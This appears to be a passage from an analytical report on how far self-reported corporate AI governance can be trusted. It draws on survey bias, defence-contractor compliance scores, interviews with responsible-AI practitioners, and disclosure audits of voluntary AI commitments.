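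Allen cites an argument by Yotzov and colleagues that business executives are best placed to describe their firm's use of AI. This is plausible for use, because an executive signs the contracts and hears about the large projects. It is less plausible for controls, because the reviewer who has eight seconds per file knows more about what happens to the applications than an executive who sees only the manual and the budget.

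### The flattering answer

Survey respondents tend to give answers that make them or their firm look good. This is called *social desirability bias*. Allen suggests that the bias has probably switched from lowering reported AI use to raising it. When chatbots were new and companies worried about security, people may have hidden their use of them. Senior leaders now face pressure to show that they are using AI to become more efficient, so they may exaggerate their use. Allen does not estimate the size of either effect and calls for more research.

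The Australian data are weak evidence of the bias. Organisations that used the self-assessment tool rated their own ability at 5.9 out of 10, whereas the panel's average was 7.4. The tool's users were filling in a form to get a private report, so they had little reason to flatter themselves. But the two questions were worded differently, and managers who seek out such a tool may already be worried about their AI governance, so candour may not explain any of the difference.

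A survey alone can't distinguish executives who knowingly exaggerate from those who are honestly mistaken, because both answer "yes" when their firm has no working control. Promising anonymity may persuade an executive to stop exaggerating, but it won't correct one who believes the control works.

### Why governance is harder to ask about than use

The Census question is about whether a business used AI in the past two weeks. The respondent may have used it that morning, and can check the software bills if unsure. "Do you have effective human oversight of AI?" is harder to answer. The respondent must know which systems the firm runs, whether a person reviews each one and whether the review changes anything, and then judge whether the oversight is effective.

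Hardly anyone disapproves of human oversight, so "yes" is also the safer answer. Respondents may overstate or understate their use of AI depending on their company's attitude towards AI, but inaccurate answers about governance will probably overstate it at nearly every company.

Economists can also check firms' answers about AI use against separate surveys of workers. In November 2025, about 41 per cent of the US workforce reported using generative AI for their job. Comparing the two sources led economists to notice that something was wrong with the old Census question. There is no similar survey of reviewers, testers and rejected applicants to show when executives are wrong about their controls.

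### What a result of 72 per cent can mean

The effect of false answers is easy to calculate. *Sensitivity* is the share of firms with a working control that say they have one. The *false-yes rate* is the share of firms without a working control that also say they have one. The survey result is then:

observed yes = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-yes rate

Suppose that every firm with a working control reports it, so that sensitivity is 1. If 30 per cent of firms have the control and 60 per cent of the rest say they do, 72 per cent of firms will answer "yes" (30 per cent plus 60 per cent of 70 per cent). More than half of those firms would have no working control.

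The same 72 per cent is consistent with very different facts.

| False-yes rate | True share of firms with a working control |
|---|---|
| 0% | 72% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 40% | 53% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 70% | 7% |

Changes between surveys are no more reliable. Suppose 65 per cent of executives say yes one year and 72 per cent the next. If the false-yes rate stayed at 60 per cent, the true share rose from 12.5 to 30 per cent, and the survey captured less than half of the increase. But if the true share stayed at 12.5 per cent and the false-yes rate rose from 60 to 68 per cent, the survey would show the same rise. This could easily happen in a year when heavy press coverage of AI governance teaches executives what they are supposed to say.

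Pollsters usually report only the sampling error, which is about 4 percentage points for 525 respondents. It measures how much the result would vary if they asked the same question of another sample of the same size. The margin for the difference between two such surveys is a little under 6 points, so a rise of 7 points would be statistically significant. The test would correctly show that more firms say "yes", but not whether more firms have the control.

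False answers also magnify the sampling error. An analyst who knew that the false-yes rate was exactly 60 per cent could calculate the true share from the survey result, but would have to divide by 0.4, which turns an error of 4 points into one of 10. Interviewing more people would reduce that error, but not the uncertainty about the false-yes rate, which in the table moves the estimate by 65 points.

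### Asking about practices as well as confidence

The Australian index partly addresses this problem. Fifth Quadrant asked respondents to rate their organisation's performance from 0 to 10 in various areas and to say which of 45 specific practices it had implemented.

| Area | Rated 8 or higher | Related practice | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | 58% | Specific oversight and control measures | 23% |
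| Monitoring and auditing | 56% | Mechanisms for ongoing auditing | 31% |
| Leaders' accountability | 51% | Clearly designated roles | 25% |
| Testing | 54% | Regular rigorous testing | 34% |
| Informing people about AI | 54% | Informed relevant stakeholders | 41% |
| Keeping records | 52% | Comprehensive documentation of AI development | 49% |

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) calls the gap between confidence and implementation the study's most significant finding. The gap is small for documentation, which produces written records, and largest for human oversight, which is much harder to observe.

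The 35-point gap on human oversight comes partly from how Fifth Quadrant paired the questions. The practice it chose was having measures that reflect the self-learning or autonomous nature of an AI system, which a firm that only uses a simple scoring tool may not need. A closer match is having mechanisms that let a person intervene in critical AI decisions, which 37 per cent had implemented. Using that practice instead reduces the gap to 21 points.

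Two other answers differ even more, although they are closer in meaning. Eighty per cent agreed that their organisation had a timely process that lets people challenge the use or outcomes of its AI systems, but only 36 per cent said they had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. Some organisations may have an informal process that works well. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and fewer will claim to have done a particular thing.

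In the least advanced band of organisations, 40 per cent were highly confident in their human control of AI, but only 17 per cent had a way for a person to intervene. This band had just 70 respondents, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The answers about practices are still self-reports, and another problem is that the scoring gives credit for plans. Each practice earns two points if the organisation has implemented it and one if it plans to. An organisation that had implemented none of the 45 practices but planned them all would score 50 out of 100, enough to put it in the band that Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing".

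### Interviewers who do not reveal the scoring

Economists who study management faced the same difficulty two decades ago, because managers generally say that their factory is well run. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed a different kind of interview, which became the World Management Survey. Their first large study, published in 2007, covered 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

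A trained interviewer telephones a plant manager and asks open questions about 18 practices. The interviewer asks how the plant monitors its performance, who sees the results and what happened after the last bad result, rather than just whether the plant monitors performance. The interviewer scores each practice from 1 to 5 against written descriptions. The manager doesn't know that the conversation is being scored, and the interviewer doesn't know how profitable the firm is, so neither can easily bias the scores.

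Bloom and Van Reenen tested the method by having different interviewers speak to different managers at 64 of the firms. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.73, so one manager's answers give a useful but noisy picture of a firm. The researchers also asked managers to rate their company's management, excluding themselves. These ratings averaged about 7 out of 10 and had little connection with the firm's productivity, whereas the interviewers' scores predicted it.

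This approach would suit AI governance well. An interviewer could ask a manager to describe the last AI system the company decided not to launch. A manager who can name the system, the date, the failed test and the person who stopped the project would score 5, and one who talks only about the company's values would score 1. An executive who has learned the right vocabulary can still bluff, but inventing a whole episode is harder than ticking a box. The main drawback is that each interview takes most of an hour and the interviewers need training. Companies may also forbid staff to discuss a cancelled product with outsiders.

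Speaking to several people in each firm also helps, but only if their mistakes are independent. Two executives who have read the same manual will agree and may both be wrong. It would be better to speak to the manager who wrote the policy and an employee who has to carry it out. Their disagreements would show how often a policy that exists at head office has not reached the people doing the work.

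### Questions that protect the respondent

Researchers who study bribery and drug use have developed ways to ask about things that people prefer to hide. The World Bank asks managers about informal payments by "establishments like this one", so that nobody has to confess. A survey of AI governance could similarly ask how often companies in the respondent's industry skip a required review. But the answers may reflect gossip or newspaper stories instead of the respondent's own firm.

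Another technique, called randomised response, protects executives who admit that their company has launched an AI system without its required review. Each executive secretly tosses a coin before answering. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether a particular company skipped a review. If 70 per cent say "yes", about 50 points came from the coin. The other 20 points came from the half who answered honestly, so about 40 per cent of companies skipped a review.

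The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 525 respondents, the margin of error on that 40 per cent would be about 8 points, roughly double that of a direct question. The method also works only against concealment, because an executive who doesn't know that a review was skipped will honestly report that none was.

### Self-assessed scores and inspected ones

The remaining option is to ask for evidence. US defence contractors provide the best-documented comparison between what firms report about their controls and what inspectors find. Contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 cybersecurity requirements and report a score showing how fully they meet them. A perfect score is 110, and each unmet requirement lowers it, to a minimum of −203.

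DIBCAC (2020), the Pentagon centre that assesses contractors' cybersecurity, describes three levels of checking. The contractor can assess itself, officials can review its documents, or officials can watch its staff to confirm that the controls work. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2021) assigned a self-assessment a confidence level of "Low", "because it is a self-generated score".

In January 2021, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104, meaning it had lost 6 of the 313 points that a contractor can lose. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, a loss of 252 points. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company admitted these facts when it settled.

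Another contractor, LOGZONE, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, but government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that the claims against LOGZONE are allegations and that nobody has determined liability. Some of its controls could also have lapsed between the two scores.

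These cases are striking because the contractors had a fixed list of requirements, a published scoring method and a legal duty to be truthful. An executive answering a poll on AI governance has none of these. But an official inspection and a whistleblower's lawsuit revealed the cases, and they are presumably among the worst, so they don't show how much a typical contractor exaggerates.

Wider evidence suggests that the problem is common. Around 2022, the director of the Pentagon's assessment centre said that its experts had assessed 220 contractors over three years and that three-quarters had failed to implement baseline controls (README, *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*). The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) issued five audit reports between 2018 and 2023 on contractors' inconsistent implementation of these requirements. Neither source compares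 the inspectors' findings with the same contractors' own scores, so a false-yes rate can't be calculated from either. Many contractors may not even have claimed to comply, since the average self-assessed score in a 2022 survey was −25 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

By 2026 that average had risen to +51. But the share of respondents who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94 per cent in 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025 and 65 per cent in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). The survey covered 302 contractors, and its sponsor, CyberSheath, sells compliance services to them.

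Its other results give some reason for doubt. An average of +51 means contractors claim about four-fifths of the available points, but only 63 per cent reported using multifactor authentication, one of the 110 requirements, and 44 per cent reported managing vulnerabilities.

Contractors may have lost confidence because they expected to be checked. When they answered the survey in May 2026, outside assessments were due to become compulsory for many of them in November. The government suspended that plan in July, and MeriTalk reports that the self-assessment requirements stayed in place during a 60-day review. Next year's survey may show whether confidence recovers when inspection is less likely. Among contractors that had already had an outside assessment, 63 per cent said they passed at the first attempt, though nearly all had paid for help to prepare.

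The clearest comparison comes from government agencies in New South Wales, which must rate their own cybersecurity every year. One stated aim of the NSW Auditor-General's *Compliance with the NSW Cyber Security Policy* was to verify these ratings. The auditors checked nine agencies. According to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*, all nine had overstated their level on at least one requirement, and seven had reported levels that the evidence did not support.

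Only five of the 104 agencies that reported rated themselves at level three or above on a five-point scale, so a modest self-rating can still be too high. This weakens Fifth Quadrant's argument, based on its self-assessment tool, that organisations rating themselves at 5.9 out of 10 are not overstating their progress because their index scores are also low. Both numbers came from the organisations, and nobody inspected their controls.

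Few of the New South Wales ratings were checked. iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value* reports that the state's central cybersecurity office had audited none of them, though its own schedule called for audits from 2020–21. In a later year, IDM's *NSW Government's Digital Defences Found Wanting* reports, 59 per cent of agencies still had no independent assurance of their cybersecurity assessments.

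Researchers could correct a survey without inspecting every firm. Suppose that 72 per cent of 525 firms say they have a working control. Inspectors visit 50 of the firms that said yes, chosen at random, and find that the control works in 21. Then about 42 per cent of the "yes" answers are true, and the best estimate for all firms is 42 per cent of 72 per cent, or roughly 30 per cent. With only 50 visits, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, but that would still rule out a true figure close to 72 per cent.

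Firms with poor controls would be the most likely to refuse an inspection, so the researchers would have to require firms to agree to one before taking part in the survey. The researchers would also need to define what counts as a working control, because AI governance has no settled equivalent of the 110 cybersecurity requirements.

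## What do people who work on AI inside firms report?

Executives who answer polls about AI governance often have little to do with the daily work. Researchers have also questioned the engineers, designers, product managers and ethics specialists who are supposed to carry out the policies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 such studies, published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies cover *responsible AI*, the usual corporate name for work on fairness, safety, transparency and accountability.

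They found that staff are more aware of these issues than they were in 2019, and that more companies have specialists and routines for handling them. But more than 120 of the studies report that staff lack the knowledge or training to do the work well, and more than 120 report that companies prioritize building and releasing products over it.

### More specialists and more routine

In the earliest studies, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job, and some believed their systems raised no such issues. Those who tested for bias often improvised. Some found a problem by chance, or started checking after talking with a colleague.

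Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven interviewees did their responsible AI work on top of their official job, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to go into use.

Studies published since 2023 describe a more settled profession. Companies employ responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some teams have a standard procedure for fairness testing, and good documentation counts towards some employees' performance targets. According to Deng and colleagues, some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and set up committees to oversee them. These changes are progress on the second and third of the six steps from promise to safer outcome,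 where a firm writes a policy and assigns people to it, and to some extent on the fourth, where staff carry out the control.

The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain because most of the evidence compares different people at different companies. Some of the later studies interviewed fairness specialists, who are more likely than other developers to have a testing routine. Bughin (2024), one of the surveys that Deng and colleagues cite as a sign of growing awareness, questioned more than 1,000 senior executives, so it has the same weaknesses as the consultancy polls.

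Repeat interviews offer a better comparison. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Deng and colleagues describe the second round as a return to the same 26 practitioners, so the other interviewees presumably took part only once. These 26 thought that people in their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important. A change of sample can't explain that answer, but developers who had left the industry in frustration would have been harder to interview again, and those who stayed may have learned what they were expected to say.

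### Persuading one team at a time

Ali and colleagues studied responsible AI work around 2022 by interviewing 25 people, most of whom did or had done such work at technology and consulting firms with at least 6,000 employees. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics. They did not watch anyone at work inside a company.

Most of the study's interviewees had no authority to require product changes, so they relied on persuasion. Kate (a pseudonym), a researcher, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results. Ayesha had to be careful not to message engineers too often. Ethics staff focused on teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the others, so whether a product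 got a proper review depended partly on which team was building it.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed Siva, a director who oversaw highly automated products. He had never consulted his company's fairness team and saw no need to, because each team had its own standards and the company was "well-managed". He could sincerely have given the company the highest rating in an executive survey, although academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

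The researchers then contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or ethics team at their company. Six replies are too few to establish much about the industry, but a team that product managers have never heard of probably doesn't review many of their products.

Raising a concern could also be personally risky. Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous employer and left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch and then had to act as a whistleblower without protection. Interviewees thought colleagues from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

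A small minority described a more formal system that required an impact assessment at the start of every project and a committee review of sensitive projects. They mostly liked it. The later studies in Deng and colleagues' review suggest that such systems have since become more common.

### Product managers without clear guidance

The ethics staff believed that product managers held the power, since they set a team's priorities and decide how to use its time. Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in several countries through Prolific, an online panel. All 303 had listed their field as product management, but only about half said "product manager" best described their role, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing.

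When asked what made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, 77 per cent of respondents chose a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. The next most common answers were a lack of resources or tools (46 per cent), of training (39 per cent) and of incentives (37 per cent). The 77 per cent figure should be treated with some caution because 27 per cent chose "none", which brings the total above 100 per cent. Either some people ticked both or one of the figures is wrong.

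One interviewee, Jae, said that people about to release an AI product often don't know what to test or how to think about the harm it could do. Part of the difficulty is that the developers of the underlying models publish little about their training data, so a product manager who builds on someone else's model may have no way to find out which biases it contains.

In these conditions, product managers mostly take the steps they can take alone. Interviewees described checking a model's output by instinct and keeping private data out of the model. The survey results show a similar pattern. Smith and colleagues classify each practice by whether an individual can do it with little effort or needs resources from the organisation.

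| Practice | Share who had done it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 46.9% | Individual |
| Took training in responsible AI | 42.6% | Organisational |
| Asked about the limits of the data or model | 38.3% | Individual |
| Built in transparency, such as documentation | 30.7% | Individual |
| Used methods for explaining a model's output | 30.4% | Organisational |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30.0% | Organisational |
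| Audited generative AI tools | 25.4% | Organisational |
| Tried to make the system fail (adversarial testing) | 14.2% | Organisational |
| None of these | 19.8% | |

About 80 per cent had done at least one of these things, but that figure would include anyone who had only taken a course. Training is also an exception to the pattern, because it is the second most common practice even though it needs the employer's money. It is the only organisational practice on the list that can't reveal a fault in the product, so it can't delay the release.

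People whose employer had a policy on generative AI, committed leaders or stated principles were more likely to report each practice. The largest difference was for adversarial testing, where the odds were about 14 times as high among people whose employer had a policy. The difference in probability is less extreme. If 5 per cent of people without a policy did adversarial testing, about 43 per cent of people with one would. The estimate is imprecise because only about 43 respondents had done any. The same person also reported both the policy and the practice, so respondents inclined to tick boxes would make the two look connected. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that policies are only for show.

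Most practices were more common where incentives were clear, but the difference was not statistically significant for protecting privacy or building in transparency. That makes sense if people do these two things on their own initiative.

Product managers thought their job was to apply standards that senior managers had set, and some assumed that another team had already checked the product. Peter said he trusted that his colleagues had approved the tools he used. Engineers in earlier studies looked to product managers for ethical decisions, while the product managers looked to senior managers or specialist teams. The specialists whom Ali and colleagues met had no authority to decide, so everyone in such a company can believe that somebody else is responsible.

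### Where the steps break

Staff describe obstacles at different points between a policy and a safer outcome. Some policies are too general for anyone to apply. More than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report this problem with guidelines and tools. In studies published as recently as 2024 and 2025, staff described trouble fitting company policies into their engineering work. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues recommended a tool for measuring fairness, and engineers asked him whether they needed to reach 80 or 85 per cent. He often had no clear answer or legal standard to give them.

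A firm may assign capable people to responsible AI, then undo this by reorganising them or the product teams they work with. James, a doctoral student, had three different bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried. Frequent changes are especially damaging when the work depends on persuasion, because staff must build new relationships with each new team.

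Company goals affect the fourth step, because employees who neglect a control often lose nothing by it. Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that people's careers depended on targets for revenue or monthly users. Jae told Smith and colleagues that promotions depended on releasing products. Rakova and colleagues heard that, in 2019, some volunteers had trouble fitting their responsible AI work into their performance reviews.

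Ethics staff have tried to produce their own numbers. James's job was to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm, but he never saw anyone find convincing enough evidence. Widder's *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, based on 75 interviews with technologists, found that some ethics work had gained authority by becoming automated or quantified. This may help staff be heard, but it favours harms that are easy to count.

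Launch deadlines cause the most problems between the fourth and fifth steps. Product teams often asked for an ethics review after they had trained a model and shortly before its planned release. Even a proper review might change very little at that point, because a major change meant missing the release date. Reviewers who joined while a team was still designing the product had much better experiences. Deadlines can also weaken the fourth step, as staff in studies from 2024 and 2025 reported having time only for superficial tests.

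Even a timely review may fail at the fifth step if the reviewer has no power to stop a release. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team when it got in the way of a launch. By contrast, half of the technology executives in EY's March 2026 poll said that the people in charge of AI governance or ethics had the power to halt a project. Companies may have granted this power since 2022, or it may exist in company policy without anyone daring to use it. Rakova and colleagues' workshop had recommended a right of veto at several levels of the organisation, which would at least make the power depend less on one person's courage.

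Compliance documents break the same step, but less noticeably. Staff in several studies feared that their work was turning into box-ticking, with forms that nobody used to make decisions. Michael, a product manager, described a tool that records where each dataset came from and gives it a number once somebody approves it. If a security or compliance reviewer has a question, he can supply the number. This record makes a later audit much easier, but it can't show whether the approver looked at the data carefully.

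Poor training can undermine the sixth step even after a control has changed a decision. In a 2022 study by Deng and co-authors, some practitioners tried to prevent bias by removing people's sex from the data. If the remaining data still reveal it, for example through a career break for maternity leave, the model can still disadvantage women. Other studies found practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing which one suited their system. A company in this position has carried out its policy and changed its product, and may sincerely believe it has fixed the problem.

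Since 2019, companies have made the most progress on things they can list: policies, job titles, tests and documents. Several remaining obstacles affect what happens after a test or review. Deng and colleagues warn that the new structures could satisfy regulators without changing products, the pattern Edelman described in employers' responses to civil rights law.

### Employees who hide their use of AI

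Most companies use AI without building it, and their rules are for ordinary staff. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked such staff what they actually do. They ran the study with KPMG, which advises companies on AI. It surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). More than 32,000 were workers, and 58 per cent of employees used AI intentionally at work (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

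HR Grapevine (2025) reports that almost half of respondents admitted using AI inappropriately, that nearly half had uploaded company data to public AI tools, and that two-thirds did not check the accuracy of the answers they got.

Employees' reports of misusing AI varied between countries. In Australia, 44 per cent said they had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines, compared with 56 per cent in China, according to two summaries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025). In the same summaries, 46 per cent in Australia and 75 per cent in China said they had used AI inappropriately. Chinese employees may break more rules, or they may be more willing to admit it.

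Melbourne Business School reports that 48 per cent of Australian employees who use AI had broken company policy and 60 per cent had hidden their use. Yet only 30 per cent of Australian employees said their organisation had a policy on generative AI. Some who said they broke policy presumably meant older rules, such as those on confidential data.

Jersey Finance's *Global Study* found that only 40 per cent of respondents worldwide said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. Leaders in two of the 2026 consultancy polls reported AI principles or policies more than twice as often. Those polls covered large organisations and took place more than a year later, which probably explains part of the difference. Some of it may also come from employees who don't know that their employer has a policy. Such a policy fails before the fourth step, because employees can't deliberately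 follow a rule they don't know about.

Executives do seem to know that staff break the rules, since 79 per cent said so in the poll that Stacker reported. That figure doesn't show that executives think rule-breaking is more common than employees do, because an executive could truthfully say that employees get around the rules even if only five people in a company of 100 did so.

A survey of employees is a better source on how many staff break AI rules, because executives can't report what staff have hidden from them. The true shares may well be higher than those reported, since employees gain nothing by admitting that they broke a rule. But the published figures don't show how often people broke the rules, or whether they pasted a customer list into a chatbot or only asked it to shorten an email.

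Stricter rules could make the problem harder to see. Gillespie told HR Grapevine that people feel they must use AI to keep up, and that they hide it if their employer forbids it. A company that bans chatbots may then hear of fewer breaches even if just as many, or more, occur.

### Interviews are self-reports too

People who do responsible AI work know more about it than most executives, but their accounts are still self-reports, and researchers have seldom watched anyone apply a control. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some combined these methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks about what they are doing, and two were controlled experiments.

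Ethics staff may also have reasons to blame their employer. If a product team ignores their advice, it is more comfortable to blame deadlines than their own advice. Researchers sometimes encourage such answers. Ali and colleagues told interviewees they were interested in organisational barriers, and people who agreed to talk on those terms were likely to describe some. This weakens the evidence from the many studies that found a lack of support, and the number of studies doesn't show what share of companies have the problem.

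The interviews could also understate the problems, because the employees with the worst stories may have been the least free to tell them. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four of those who took part would not let the researchers record them.

These accounts are more credible because people with different interests describe the same obstacles. Ethics staff complain that product managers put the launch first, and product managers agree that they are under pressure to do so. Many interviewees also describe particular events, such as a late review or a change of boss. A researcher with access to company records could check these events, whereas an executive's rating of the firm's "maturity" includes no such details to check.

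Technology companies have been involved in much of this research. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion. They report wider use of fairness toolkits as a sign of progress, including Microsoft's Fairlearn, which one of them helped to introduce. One of Ali's co-authors worked at Google, and Google funded the product manager study. These ties are more reason to question the evidence of progress than the evidence of obstacles, because the obstacles don't make the industry look good.

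The review also covers some parts of the industry poorly. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia. Most of the reviewed studies examined systems that make predictions, such as scores for job applicants, rather than the generative models that now dominate the field. Deng and colleagues are unsure whether the findings apply to the companies that build generative models, and call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

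## What do public disclosures show about voluntary AI pledges?

Researchers have seldom watched AI companies at work, but anyone can read what they publish. A *disclosure audit* is an outside study that scores firms on what they have made public. It can cover companies whose employees may not talk to researchers, and others can check its scores against the same documents. But a careful company that publishes little can score lower than a careless one that publishes a lot.

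### Turning a promise into points

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each company promised to test its models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model. Each also promised to reward outsiders who reported faults, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what its models could and couldn't do. The last two promises, to research risks to society and to help solve society's greatest problems, were much vaguer.

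Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the companies' documents for evidence that the companies had kept their eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, then searched blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents, partly with an AI search tool. They counted only what a company itself had published by the end of 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. A company got one point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero if they didn't, whatever the reason.

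Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That rate is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, because the companies received about half the available points, and two people who each awarded half the points at random would agree about half the time.

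Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the pledges. Companies promised to protect children, for example, without specifying how. Meta got the point for that pledge for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

Companies pledged to "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs", which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. The indicator for this pledge is whether a company's programme covers its AI systems, and seven of the 16 companies got the point. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the longer version of the study, lists the reasons for each score. Adobe got the point because it had extended its programme to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce cited its programme as proof of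 compliance but didn't get the point because it didn't specify that the programme covered AI. Salesforce may still pay for reports about its AI systems, since the score depends on what it disclosed.

### How the White House signatories scored

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 per cent, and the average was about 52 per cent. The findings largely match those of the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who in 2024 asked the first seven signatories what they had done and heard back from six.

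The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic stated that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The longer version gives an average of 23 per cent, six points higher, because it credits Palantir with all three security points, while the published scores give it none.

The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. Membership alone could earn a company two of the 30 points for sharing information, but that explains little of the members' lead of over 30 percentage points.

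The scores don't show whether the pledges changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they presumably would have done that anyway to sell them. Companies that signed in the first round scored about 25 points higher than those that signed in the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. All 15 companies in those two rounds had at least 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring.

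The scores also describe documents that are now almost two years old. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that xAI and five of the 16 companies signed a new voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Researchers could score the accord in the same way if its promises are specific enough to turn into indicators.

### Reading the reports of 3,000 companies

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO used a similar method on a much larger group of companies, most of them outside the technology industry. They gave more places in the sample to sectors where AI seemed riskier for workers, then picked the largest companies in each sector by market value and number of employees. They aimed to draw about 60 per cent of the companies from developed markets, and also let investors nominate companies. The results therefore describe large companies, and small firms probably publish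 even less.

A language model read each company's annual reports, policies and web pages and filled in a questionnaire. It could record an answer only if a document explicitly supported it. Otherwise, the researchers coded the item as "insufficient information". Analysts checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to their entries.

| What the company publicly reports | Share of companies |
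|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| Following an AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy of having a human oversee AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

Twenty-four per cent of the companies with an AI strategy also reported a policy for evaluating the data used to train their AI systems. These companies make up about one in ten of the whole sample.

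The full study by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 13 per cent of companies had publicly committed to a governance framework. The launch announcement said one in ten, which Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* repeats as 10 per cent. More than half of the committed companies named the EU's AI Act as their framework, so some of these voluntary commitments amount to statements that the company follows the law. Nearly half of the companies naming the Act operate outside the EU, although it can still apply to them if they sell there.

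More companies report AI strategies and board oversight, which are easy to announce, than report the registers and checks that staff would use in daily work. This pattern would appear if companies adopted policies and neglected to carry them out. But it could also appear if every company had a register, because annual reports routinely describe what boards do and rarely describe internal lists of software. The study can't separate these explanations. Sixty per cent of the companies worth at least $50 billion report an AI strategy, against 33 per cent of those worth under $2 billion, but larger companies also employ more people to write reports, which may explain some of the difference.

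Companies often don't disclose that they use AI at all. Only 15 per cent state publicly that they use it in human resources, and an employer that doesn't disclose its hiring software is unlikely to publish a policy on who reviews the software's rejections.

The study found that 72 per cent of companies do not *report* any AI impact assessment, and it cautions that a lack of disclosure does not confirm inaction. An article by Thomson Reuters, the company behind the foundation, misstates this finding, saying that 72 per cent "conduct no AI impact assessments".

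The consultancy polls have the opposite problem, because they counted policies that executives reported without anyone asking to see them, whereas the language model analysis counted only written evidence. Even for the same companies and policy, the polls would tend to produce a higher figure.

### An index of openness and an index of safety

Two indexes score developers repeatedly, which in principle shows whether they are improving. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about topics such as training data, risks and economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest, and Stanford University (2025) describes three groups of companies that scored around 75, 35 and 15.

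The two averages are not directly comparable because, for the 2025 edition, the researchers revised the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, both for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Adding companies can't explain that drop, but harder indicators could explain part of it. To find out how much, the researchers would have to score the 2024 documents against the 2025 indicators.

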